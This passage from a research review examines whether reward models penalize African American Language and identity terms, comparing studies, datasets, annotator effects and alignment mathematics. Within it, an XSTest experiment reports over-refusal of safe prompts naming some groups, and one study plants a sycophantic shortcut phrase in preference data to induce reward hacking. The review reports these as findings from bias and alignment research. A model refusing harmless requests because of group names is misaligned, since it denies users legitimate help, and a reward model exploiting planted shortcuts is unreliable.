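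The 4-point loss also needs to be compared with the effect of rewording alone. In *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a language model paraphrased RewardBench items without changing the dialect, and a reward model trained in the standard way lost between 5 and 12 points, depending on the category. The comparison is rough because a paraphrase can improve a badly written response and so shrink the real difference in quality. Fixed translation rules are less likely to do this. Still, reward models are evidently so sensitive to rewording that a 4-point loss may have nothing to do with AAL in particular. Testing the same 17 models on an equally heavy rewording within SAE would provide the missing control.

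### Machine-made AAL and AAL written by people

Mire and colleagues tested for a direct penalty by comparing how models scored the SAE and AAL versions of the same text. All 17 models scored the machine-translated AAL lower on average. The average reward gap, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, ranged from −0.44 to −1.03. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the SAE version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the least affected model and 85% for the most affected.

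They then repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs written by people. Most paired a tweet in AAL with a person's rewrite of it in SAE, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. This time six reward models favored SAE, nine favored AAL, and two had no significant preference. The average effect slightly favored AAL (+0.07). The three strongest preferences for AAL came from DPO models. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, five favored SAE and five favored AAL.

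Spelling is the obvious explanation for a consistent penalty on one dataset and none on the other. In the published examples, PhonATe turned "types" into "tops", "details" into "deatals" and "euthanize" into "ufenize". Few AAL speakers would spell these words that way, and a reader who took them for typing errors could reasonably mark the answer down. Any part of the penalty that comes from these misspellings is not spurious, because they do make the text worse. The reported scores are for texts with both grammar and spelling changes, so they cannot separate the two effects. Scoring the answers after applying only the grammar rules would be an easy way to do so.

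The direction of translation is a less obvious problem. The RewardBench texts were written in SAE and translated into AAL, while the tweets were written in AAL and translated into SAE. Translated text is often a little awkward, so a reward model that gives awkward text lower scores would favor SAE on RewardBench and AAL on the tweets, even if dialect itself had no effect on its scores.

The human-written pairs also have weaknesses. They consist of tweets, which are unlike chatbot answers and respond to no prompt, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank. Mire and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the machine-translated data and call for pairs written by AAL speakers in the usual prompt-and-response format. Until someone collects such pairs, the evidence that reward models generally penalize AAL in responses is considerably weaker than the results on translated text suggest.

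In a second analysis of the tweets, the researchers used the Blodgett estimator to estimate each text's probability of being AAL, then correlated that probability with the text's score. The results were just as mixed, with scores falling as texts became more AAL-like in nine models and rising in eight. Because these correlations compare different texts, they also reflect differences in subject.

### How much AAL the preference data contain

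Public training data were available for 13 of the 17 reward models. Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 examples from each preference dataset, used the same estimator to calculate the probability of AAL, and averaged the results for each model. The averages were between 5% and 8%, compared with 39% for the human-written AAL and 19% for the SAE rewrites.

These figures of 5% to 8% support the claim that AAL is rare in preference data, but they do not give a usable estimate of how rare. RewardBench's original responses, which are almost entirely in SAE, average 6% on the same estimator, so the preference datasets score about as low as text with practically no AAL. The estimator is also not very sensitive to AAL, since translating the RewardBench responses into AAL raised its estimate only to 10%.

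Mire and colleagues suggest that this scarcity partly explains the loss of accuracy. That is plausible, but the 13 models all fall within the same narrow range, so there is no reward model trained on plenty of AAL to compare them with. AAL is also scarce in pretraining corpora, and either shortage could cause a reward model to handle it badly.

The published tables do allow a rough comparison of the two sources, which the researchers did not make themselves. Two of the reward models learned from the same preference data but have different base models, and four others share a base model but learned from different data. Negative numbers mean that the AAL version scored lower:

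| Reward model | Base model | Preference data | Machine-made AAL | Human-written AAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B | mixture with safety data | −1.03 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-2B baseline | Gemma 2B | the same mixture | −0.58 | +0.17 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 8B | a 700,000-pair collection | −0.87 | +0.26 |
| Llama-3-Tulu-2-8B | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | −0.93 | +0.03 |
| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | ten datasets | −0.71 | −0.05 |
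| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | the same ten and one more | −0.68 | −0.25 |

On human-written text, the results for the reward models built on Gemma and Mistral differ by 0.25 and have opposite signs. The results for the four models built on Llama 3 8B differ by as much as 0.51, so preference data and training settings seem to matter at least as much as the base model. The pattern reverses on machine-made text, where the Gemma and Mistral results differ by 0.45 and the Llama results by at most 0.25. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the base model, because different teams trained the models and the Mistral model is almost three times the size of the Gemma one. Still, they do not support the idea that pretraining determines how a reward model treats AAL.

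### Prediction loss and gradients

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for the problem at an earlier stage of training, in nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Elle tested them on 1,200 problems in programming, logic, math and planning, each in an SAE and an AAL version. All nine models had a higher loss on the AAL versions, by 0.56 on average, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token was only 57% as high as for SAE. The difference varied little, from 0.47 to 0.66, across models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, so size did not remove it.

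Tokenization explains at most part of this. Tokenizers split AAL tweets into about 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE equivalents. When Elle made instruction-tuned models read the problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap between SAE and AAL narrowed in four models and widened in five.

Elle also compared gradients. The gradient of the loss on a document gives the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. If a model learned the same thing from both versions of a problem, the two gradients should point in similar directions. Elle compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and measured the cosine similarity

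$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over the nine models:

| SAE problem compared with | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| a different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| itself with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| itself with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| itself with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
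| its AAL version | 0.35 |
| itself with random capitals | 0.34 |
| itself with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Elle concludes that models find a problem in AAL harder to learn from than an unrelated problem in SAE. The bottom two rows suggest a more modest reading. Writing a problem in alternating capitals keeps every word the same but changes the gradient more than translating it into AAL does, so the measure evidently depends much more on how a text looks than on its content. The baseline of 0.57 may also be high because Elle made the problems' format as uniform as possible, which gives unrelated SAE problems something in common. A fairer baseline for the AAL row would be an SAE problem paired with the AAL version of a *different* problem. If matched pairs were more similar than those, the models would be extracting some of the same content from both dialects.

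Elle trained none of the base models, which had finished pretraining before the study began. The higher loss could be because filters removed AAL from the corpus, or because there was little AAL on the web to start with.

A simple classifier could tell from an instruction-tuned model's internal state whether a problem was in SAE or AAL, with at least 99% accuracy. A reward model's scoring layer reads the same kind of internal state, so it could learn to use dialect as a clue if doing so helped it fit the preference data.

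### Changing the prompt and keeping the answer

For the reward models themselves, Elle used the same problems in a different way from Mire and colleagues. Each of ten reward models scored the correct answer to a problem twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the AAL version. The answer stayed the same. In the table, a negative gap means that the answer scored lower after the AAL prompt:

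| Task | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| Programming | −0.43 |
| Math | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | +0.08 |
| Planning | +0.14 |

Five of the ten models gave significantly higher scores after SAE prompts, three after AAL prompts, and two showed no significant difference. No gap was larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages in the table pool raw scores, so models with wider scales count for more.

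These results are compatible with the lower scores that Mire and colleagues found for translated responses. A reward model can give lower scores to answers written in AAL while its scores barely change when only the question is in AAL. The texts also differed, since phonetic respelling altered the answers in Mire and colleagues' study but the answers in the other study were unchanged.

The two kinds of gap also have different consequences. If a reward model lowered the score of every answer to an AAL prompt by the same amount, the policy would learn the same thing, as with prompts that mention a user's race. Harm would occur only if the AAL prompt shrank or reversed the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one. This test scored only right answers, but adding a wrong answer to each problem in Elle's data would make it possible to check for this.

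Two of the ten reward models help show whether a reward model inherits its dialect preference from the model it is built on. Both come from the research institute Ai2 and are built on Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the pretrained version had a gap of −0.41, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version had a gap of +0.19. If their training was otherwise the same, instruction tuning was enough to reverse the preference. Instruction tuning could also remove a filter's effect on the pretrained model before preference training begins.

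Comparing models gives a more general reason to doubt that higher prediction loss leads directly to lower reward. Every base model Elle tested had higher prediction loss on AAL than on SAE, by a similar amount. If reward models simply scored less predictable text lower, they should all favor SAE. Only some do, both on Elle's prompts and on the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects*.

In a last test, Elle used the one-word method from the research on "love" and "freedom" to compare tokens that appeared only in the AAL texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". As answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the AAL tokens scored higher in nine of ten reward models, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. Elle takes this as evidence that reward models respond to dialect in context and not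 to individual words. But the two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect. "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question in any dialect, and a list drawn from instructions and textbook problems will contain many words like it.

### Other varieties of English

Elle ran the one-word test on four more varieties of English. Tokens found only in Chicano or Singaporean English scored about 0.4 standard deviations above those found only in SAE. Appalachian tokens scored 0.13 above, and Indian tokens scored about the same as SAE ones. A rule-based translator produced the texts, and the objection about unmatched words applies to them too.

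*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that American forms outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets it examined. British forms were also harder to predict for all ten models tested, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. This comparison is useful for AAL because toxicity classifiers are not known to penalize British spelling. It suggests that a variety may be harder to predict just because it is less common, even if no filter treats it as offensive.

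*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested how well models worked out what speakers meant in transcripts of a conversation task. Instruction tuning of the Mistral model raised accuracy by 29.3% for American English, 20.3% for Nigerian English and 15.2% for Indian English, which widened the gaps between them. This stage uses example answers and no reward model, so a developer who found such a disparity in a finished chatbot could easily blame the reward model by mistake.

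None of these studies scored full responses in another variety with an ordinary reward model, so it is unknown whether an answer in a variety such as Indian English scores lower than the same answer in SAE.

### Which dialect a reply should use

A lower score for an AAL response is a mistake only if that response would have been just as good for the user. Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models take the user's dialect into account. AAL responses scored lower than SAE ones in every model, whether the prompt was in SAE (average effect −0.62) or in AAL (−0.57). Prompting in AAL therefore reduced the average disadvantage by less than a tenth. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer in SAE regardless of the user's dialect.

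The prompts weaken this test, though. Four of the eight prompts the researchers print, including "Divide 45 by 9", are identical in both versions because none of the rules applied to them. These prompts gave the reward model no sign that the user spoke AAL.

The evidence on what AAL speakers want does not favor automatic imitation. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how a language model should write in several situations. Respondents could choose SAE always, AAL always, automatic matching, a setting they could change, or no preference. Most answers favored SAE or the setting. SAE was more popular for formal uses such as email, and people were more open to AAL in casual ones. Automatic matching had more support for completing text messages, where the model continues the user's own words.

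*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek et al., 2025) had students who regularly use African American Language (AAL) rate chatbots in 100 written dialogues. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAL. The Standard American English version got the best ratings on every quality, and its lead was largest on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy AAL got the worst ratings. It differed from the lighter versions mainly in having far more phonetic respelling, which Finch and colleagues think made it look exaggerated and offensive.

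That finding changes how the results on translated text should be interpreted. PhonATe's rules produce similar respellings, so a reward model's low scores for them may match AAL speakers' own judgments. But the study is small, with 12 raters for the written chatbots and 8 for a spoken version. In speech, an African American voice improved the ratings, especially when the words were in SAE. The researchers also rewrote only the chatbot's side of each dialogue, so raters saw a chatbot using AAL with someone who had not used it first. Many people would find that odd from a human stranger too.

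Poor imitation may explain some of the dislike. Sandoval and colleagues gave language models real examples of AAL to follow, and 228 Black American annotators judged the results. On average, the annotators found the text about as authentic as transcribed interviews, and mostly neither mocking nor offensive. The main exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which they rated as slightly mocking.

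These preferences suggest that a reward model should not favor AAL just because the user writes in it. It should rank answers by their content equally well in both dialects, and it should not penalize an answer for using AAL when the user has asked for it. Such a penalty would be easy to test for with prompts that request a reply in AAL, but neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle included any. A penalty of the usual size on these prompts would be hard to defend, since most of the people surveyed wanted to be able to choose AAL.

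It is hard to build a reward that supports a dialect. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, also on the view that speakers should have the option. Their reward gave 80% of its weight to a classifier that detects grammatical and lexical features of dialect, and the rest to preserving the meaning. The training method that optimized this reward most aggressively produced the fewest recognizable dialect markers in all three model families. People judged the output of only one family, and they did not find that method's text the most dialectal. Each variety had only two judges, but the results are a reason to be wary of scoring AAL by counting its features. Developers would do better to collect preferences from people who speak it.

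## Preference data, annotators and reused classifiers as other sources

A reward model could penalize identity terms or AAL even if its base model had trained on unfiltered text. The penalty could come from the preference data, from the people who labeled the data, or from a classifier or language model used during alignment.

### Identity terms in rejected responses

In 2025, Christian and colleagues suggested that reward models learn low scores for group names from harmlessness data. A small invented dataset shows how this could happen. It has 500 pairs in which only one of the two responses names a certain group:

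| How the response uses the name | Pairs | Response with the name chosen | Response with the name rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an insult | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Harmlessly | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 70 | 430 |

A reward model that detected only the name would have to fit the bottom row. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit is the gap $d$ for which $\sigma(d) = 70/500$:

$$d = \ln\frac{70}{430} \approx -1.8.$$

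This gap would also apply to harmless mentions, so the model would predict that a judge chooses them 14% of the time, although the annotators chose them half the time. A reward model that also recognized insults could fit the first two rows separately, with a gap of $\ln(20/380) \approx -2.9$ for insults and zero for harmless mentions.

How well the base model separates abuse from neutral use therefore partly determines whether these data produce a spurious penalty. Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. found that models trained on toxicity-filtered text were worse at recognizing abuse. Filtering could make the shortcut more likely, in which case the filter and the preference data would both contribute to the penalty.

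A model that recognizes insults can still penalize harmless mentions of the name if the data contain no such mentions. The name and the insult then always occur together, so the data determine only their combined penalty of −2.9. If the model represents both features equally strongly and starts with no penalty on either, training splits the penalty equally between them, and a harmless mention lowers a response's score by about 1.5 points.

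Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a shortcut of this kind. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in about 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected one in the rest. A reward model that relied on the phrase alone would add $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ to the score of a response that started with it. They point out that more data of the same kind would not help, because it would contain the same correlation.

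It is less clear whether real preference data look like the invented table. The best-studied dataset is HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In the harmlessness part, which makes up about 27% of the pairs, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two responses, which became the rejected one.

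In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmlessness part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpfulness part. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so an identity term in the prompt cannot by itself make one of them score lower. But the reward model can learn that refusals tend to be preferred when a prompt mentions certain groups.

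Testing the original explanation requires separate counts of identity terms in chosen and rejected responses, which the audit does not give. Two other analyses come closer. *SEAL* (2024) classified 2.4% of rejected entries in HH-RLHF as discriminatory, compared with 1.3% of chosen ones. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) counted words from a public list of offensive terms in a tenth of the dataset and found 221 in rejected responses and 139 in chosen ones. Both imbalances are in the expected direction but much smaller than in the invented table, with 61% to 65% of cases on the rejected side instead of 86%. They also concern discriminatory content and offensive words, not harmless mentions of a group.

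The labels "harmless" and "harmful" are also less clear-cut than they sound. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the chosen conversations in the harmlessness part. They judged 43.7% to be harmful, including some with hostile opinions about minorities, and 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to give a meaningful answer. The other 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a useful explanation. When both responses insult a group, the group's name will often appear in both, so the loss does little to make the reward model penalize the name.

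The same researchers tested the effect of these data by training three older language models (GPT-2 large, Pythia and OPT) with DPO, once on all of HH-RLHF and once without the 4% of pairs whose prompts contained an identity term. They then measured how often each model refused prompts from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests:

| Model | Safe prompts refused, all pairs | Safe prompts refused, identity pairs removed | Unsafe prompts refused, all pairs | Unsafe prompts refused, identity pairs removed |
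|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Removing so few pairs noticeably reduced mistaken refusals in two of the three models. Part of the drop may come from the models becoming less cautious in general, since all three also refused fewer unsafe prompts. Removing the same number of other harmlessness pairs would have shown how much of the drop came from this.

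Another test kept the wording the same and changed only the group. GPT-2 large, trained on all the pairs, refused 92% of the time when a safe prompt named African Americans and 20% of the time when it contained "older". Any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as a refusal. Because these prompts ask about nonsensical forms of discrimination, that would include an honest "I'm sorry, I don't understand". This could inflate every figure, but it would not explain the large differences between groups.

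This is good evidence that preference data can make a model treat groups differently. However, the groups were named in the prompt, so it does not show that a reward model would score a response lower for naming a group.

### Annotators' attitudes

Preference data can also penalize a dialect because annotators dislike it. *Annotators with Attitudes* describes two studies that measured American annotators' beliefs with questionnaires. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, including five in AAL and five with anti-Black content. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings.

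In the first study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They rated AAL posts as more racist, but this correlation was much weaker, at 0.09, and accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No attitude significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAL posts.

In the second study, where the AAL posts could also contain swear words and slurs, conservative and traditionalist annotators rated these posts as more offensive than other annotators did. Conservatives and liberals differed most in how racist they rated posts containing the "-a" spelling of the n-word. Annotators' race did not significantly affect their ratings of AAL in either study.

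Attitudes therefore seem to affect which statements about Black people annotators tolerate more than how they judge AAL. But even a small group of annotators can affect a reward model. Suppose 20% of annotators always reject the AAL version of a response and the others choose at random. The AAL version then wins 40% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$. The usual loss does not depend on who made each choice, so the reward model would apply this gap to every user.

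Ratings of social media posts are only indirect evidence about choices between chatbot responses. Linking the two requires knowing who labels preference data, and developers have disclosed little about this. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and lists their demographics among the field's open questions. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found most of the details in early reports:

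- OpenAI used about 40 contractors for its 2022 work on GPT-3. About 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, and 90% had a university degree.
- Anthropic's crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were all based in the United States. About 68% were white, and more than 70% had a university education.
- Meta tested annotators for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, but described these tests in connection with example answers, so they may not have applied to people who compared responses. It gave no demographics.

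The survey found no demographic details of preference annotators for later GPT models, Gemini, Gemma or Qwen. Such details would be of limited help, since race did not predict how annotators rated AAL. Having the annotators judge some counterfactual pairs along with their ordinary work would be more useful.

A few people can also supply much of the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 crowdworkers who tried to elicit harmful answers from Anthropic's models. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, averaging about 1.6% each, so one of these workers could create a link between a particular group's name and harmful conversations by often using that group to provoke the models.

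Instructions to annotators can have the same effect as annotators' attitudes. *Decoding Alignment* lists grammatical correctness among the qualities that developers promote as part of helpfulness. An annotator who takes this to mean SAE grammar will reject AAL responses, even without hostility toward its speakers.

### Classifiers used again in alignment

Hauptvogel and colleagues reused a pretraining filter to label preference data. They turned the list of offensive words behind C4's blocklist into a rule that labels the response with fewer listed words as preferred, and combined it with other simple rules to label pairs automatically. On HH-RLHF, the word-list rule applied to only 1.3% of pairs and matched the human choice in 60% of them.

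Another of their rules, which may matter more for dialect, selects the text that is harder to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. This rule applied to 74.5% of pairs but agreed with the human choice only 52.7% of the time. It would tend to favor formal prose over everyday speech. The combined labels improved reward models when human-labeled data were scarce and helped less when there were more. Hauptvogel and colleagues did not measure the effect on identity terms or AAL.

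A toxicity classifier that is part of the reward could have a much larger effect. Suppose a developer subtracts twice the predicted probability of toxicity from every score. The 2018 classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2% would then add

$$-2 \times (0.98 - 0.02) = -1.92$$

to the reward gap, whatever the base model had learned and whatever the annotators preferred. Researchers have built rewards for detoxification from toxicity labels, as in *IF-GUIDE*, but commercial practice is harder to establish. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions classifiers based on language models that select "high-quality prompts and responses". It does not explain how they define quality or whether Meta also used them to filter pretraining data.

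Training on human choices alone would probably not make a reward model's scores closely match a toxicity classifier's. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) ran Detoxify on a sample of HH-RLHF and found that the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily, although very high scores were more common among the rejected ones. If a reward model trained on such data closely matched Detoxify's scores, including its mistakes on harmless sentences, that would be a reason to check whether the classifier was used elsewhere in the model's training.

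### Language models as judges

Language models now do some of the work of annotators. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes an open safety dataset annotated by both AI and more than 28 people. One language model wrote 63.6% of the dataset's prompts. For UltraFeedback, another open dataset, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts.

Filtering could also affect reward models through AI judges. If OpenAI's filters affected how GPT-4 rates a response that mentions gay people, those ratings could pass the effect to a reward model built on Llama, whose pretraining data came from Meta. An audit of Meta's filters would then miss the cause. Kumar and colleagues found that their base models differed as judges in this way before any preference training.

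GPT-4's ratings do not show a simple aversion to offensive words. In their samples of two versions of UltraFeedback, Hauptvogel and colleagues found that such words were mostly more common in chosen responses, the reverse of HH-RLHF:

| Word list | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | UltraFeedback with recalculated scores, chosen | UltraFeedback with recalculated scores, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
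| Offensive words | 139 | 221 | 41 | 38 |
| Obscene or vulgar words | 285 | 402 | 101 | 70 |
| Harmful words | 616 | 779 | 317 | 238 |

Length may explain much of the difference. Chosen responses were longer in both datasets, especially in this version of UltraFeedback, and longer responses are more likely to contain any given word. The prompts also differed, since HH-RLHF includes deliberately provocative ones. The counts therefore don't show that GPT-4 is more tolerant than human annotators, but they suggest that a reward model would not learn a general penalty on listed words from UltraFeedback's preference pairs.

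AI judges can also filter human preference data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and kept only the 11.8% in which the model judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. In HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. Annotators had often rejected these for being unhelpful.

This kind of cleaning could strengthen the shortcut in the invented table. It removes pairs in which the rejected response was harmless, which may also remove harmless mentions of groups. If the judge mistakes a harmless mention for an unsafe one, the pair survives only when that response was rejected. Counting identity terms before and after the cleaning would be a simple way to check, but the researchers did not do this.

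### Separating the causes

An experiment that varies both the filter and the preference data could distinguish most of these explanations. Researchers would pretrain the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of one crawl, then train two reward models from each version, one on each of two preference datasets. Dataset A would contain ordinary harmlessness data. Dataset B would add pairs in which responses that mention groups harmlessly are chosen as often as they are rejected, and A would get an equal number of unrelated pairs. To test dialect, B could instead contain the same responses as A, with new choices by AAL speakers.

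The table gives some possible results, with invented reward gaps. To make the gaps comparable, each is divided by the standard deviation of its model's scores on ordinary responses.

| Unfiltered, A | Unfiltered, B | Filtered, A | Filtered, B | Favored explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | Preference data |
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Pretraining filter |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | Both, acting separately |
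| −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | Filter makes the shortcut in A easier to learn |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Something common to all four |

The third and fourth rows differ in whether the filter's effect depends on the preference data. If $g_{FA}$ is the gap with filtered text and dataset A, $g_{UA}$ the gap with unfiltered text and dataset A, and so on, the interaction is

$$I = (g_{FA} - g_{UA}) - (g_{FB} - g_{UB}).$$

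It is zero in the third row and −0.6 in the fourth. A study that used only dataset A could not distinguish these cases, and one that used only dataset B would not detect the filter's effect in the fourth row.

The experiment would need repeated runs with different random seeds and a control model trained on a crawl with the same amount of text removed at random. The control would separate the effect of what the filter removes from the effect of having less text. At first, alignment should use no toxicity classifier or AI judge. Adding a classifier to the reward in a second round would show how large a gap the classifier creates on its own.

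Published studies cover parts of this design. Chehbouni and colleagues varied the preference data across three base models, but they measured refusals instead of reward gaps. Their result for Pythia was different, which may indicate an interaction between the preference data and the base model. In their 2026 experiments, Christian and colleagues held the preference data constant across Llama and Gemma, but these models differ in much more than filtering.

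Kumar and colleagues built reward models from seven base models and several preference datasets. The dataset largely determined which identity statements the reward models favored, but the size of the effect varied with the base model. In two reward models trained on the same legal advice data, racial statements changed accuracy by an average of 11.8 percentage points for the one built on Llama 7B and 5.4 points for the one built on Llama 2 7B. For gender statements, the averages were 9.6 and 5.3 points.

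Meta made both base models at the same size but trained Llama 2 on more text and a different mix of sources. Comparing them is closer to a test of pretraining data than comparing Llama with Gemma, but it does not isolate filtering and rests on one reported reward model for each base. These reward models also take both responses as input together, whereas most score each response separately. Models like those of Longpre and colleagues would be a better starting point because only the reward training would remain, which takes much less compute than pretraining.

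## From reward scores to what the aligned model says

A low reward score for a harmless answer affects users only if training on that score changes what the policy writes. Filtering can also change the policy's answers directly, because the policy starts from a model pretrained on the filtered data.

### Two effects that multiply

The formula for the ideal aligned policy gives a simple rule for comparing two answers to the same prompt. Let $y_m$ be an answer with an identity term or in AAL, and $y_c$ its counterpart. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z_x$:

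$$\frac{\pi_r(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_c \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c \mid x)} \times e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The odds of the marked answer are its odds in the starting model times a factor from the reward. A filter can lower the starting odds, and it can also make $\Delta$ more negative.

Suppose a parent asks why a classmate has two fathers, and only two answers are possible, one with the word "gay" and one without. A starting model that learned from unfiltered text gives the answer with "gay" a probability of 30%, and one that learned from filtered text gives it 15%. With $\beta = 1$, the policy writes that answer this often (all the numbers are invented):

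| Starting model learned from | No reward gap | Reward gap of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 30% | 14% |
| Filtered text | 15% | 6% |

The filter or the reward alone cuts the probability by about half, and together they cut it to a fifth of its original value. The filter multiplies the odds by 0.41, and the reward multiplies them by 0.37.

A fair reward model does not repair the filter's damage. Training penalizes every departure from the starting model, so the policy changes only when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. When two answers score the same, changing their odds doesn't raise the reward, so the policy keeps the 15-to-85 split it started with. A larger $\beta$ makes no difference, because it multiplies the difference in scores, which is zero. To bring the answer with "gay" back to 30%, the reward model would have to score it 0.89 points higher than the other. A developer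 who checked only the reward model would find no gap in scores and miss the problem.

The two effects may also be linked, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models share leanings with the language models they start from. In the simplest version, part of the reward is a constant $c$ times the log of the answer's probability under the starting model. Putting that into the formula gives

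$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\beta c}\, \exp\big(\beta\, r'(x,y)\big),$$

where $r'$ is the rest of the reward. With $c = 0.5$ and no other gap, the probabilities of 30% and 15% become 22% and 7%, so the filter now multiplies the odds by 0.26 instead of 0.41. The real link is probably much weaker, given the correlations of about 0.1 that Fein and colleagues found between reward and a response's relative probability. It also requires the policy and the reward model to come from similar base models, which was not the case for Apertus.

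### Why a reward gap may not reach the output

Some reward gaps concern answers the model would hardly ever write. If the starting model replies in AAL 10 times in 10,000, a gap of −1 lowers that to about 4. Users would not notice the change, because almost all replies would have been in SAE anyway.

The visible effect of a reward gap also depends on how the model picks its words. Many tests make it always choose the most likely next token. If two answers differ at a single token, the one with a probability of 30% then never appears, so a reward gap of −1 has no visible effect on it. An answer at 60% always appears, but the same gap lowers its probability to 36%, and it stops appearing.

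The formula also assumes that training reaches its ideal result on every prompt. Real training covers a limited set of prompts, and the reward may have little effect on others. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* has the most direct evidence of this. The study took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag, and used the Starling 7B reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, the model ranked only Morocco above the United States. For 21 countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in 2017.

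The researchers then ranked the countries by how predictable the same answers were to each of nine language models. Models from the same base family had similar rankings. The reward model's ranking correlated poorly with all nine, including that of Starling LM, the policy trained on its scores. The researchers conclude that preference training leaves the base model's preferences in place on subjects the training does not cover.

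I would not go quite that far on this evidence, because the formula suggests that reward predicts the *change* from the starting model, not the final ranking. With a small $\beta$, every country could move in the direction of its reward and the final order would still look like the starting model's. A better test would compare Starling LM with its starting model, OpenChat 3.5, and check whether the changes follow the reward. The published result does rule out a large effect on the ranking, so a reward gap doesn't by itself predict output.

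### Covert and overt prejudice

The best-known before-and-after comparison on AAL involves models that are now old. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models tweets in AAL or SAE inside prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They compared the probability each model assigned to adjectives like "lazy" or "brilliant" as the next word in the two dialects. One set of 2,019 AAL tweets came with SAE translations, so the meaning stayed the same. The dialect prompts never mentioned race, but other prompts asked about African Americans explicitly.

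The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAL were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When African Americans were mentioned explicitly, the adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In hypothetical trials where a single statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in SAE.

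To see what human feedback had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favorability of the associations, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| Prompt | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Contains AAL, no mention of race | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Alignment clearly reduced the bias in the first row but did not significantly change the one in the second. The gap between the rows more than doubled, almost entirely because the first row improved. The paper also warns that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the increase in this comparison was not significant.

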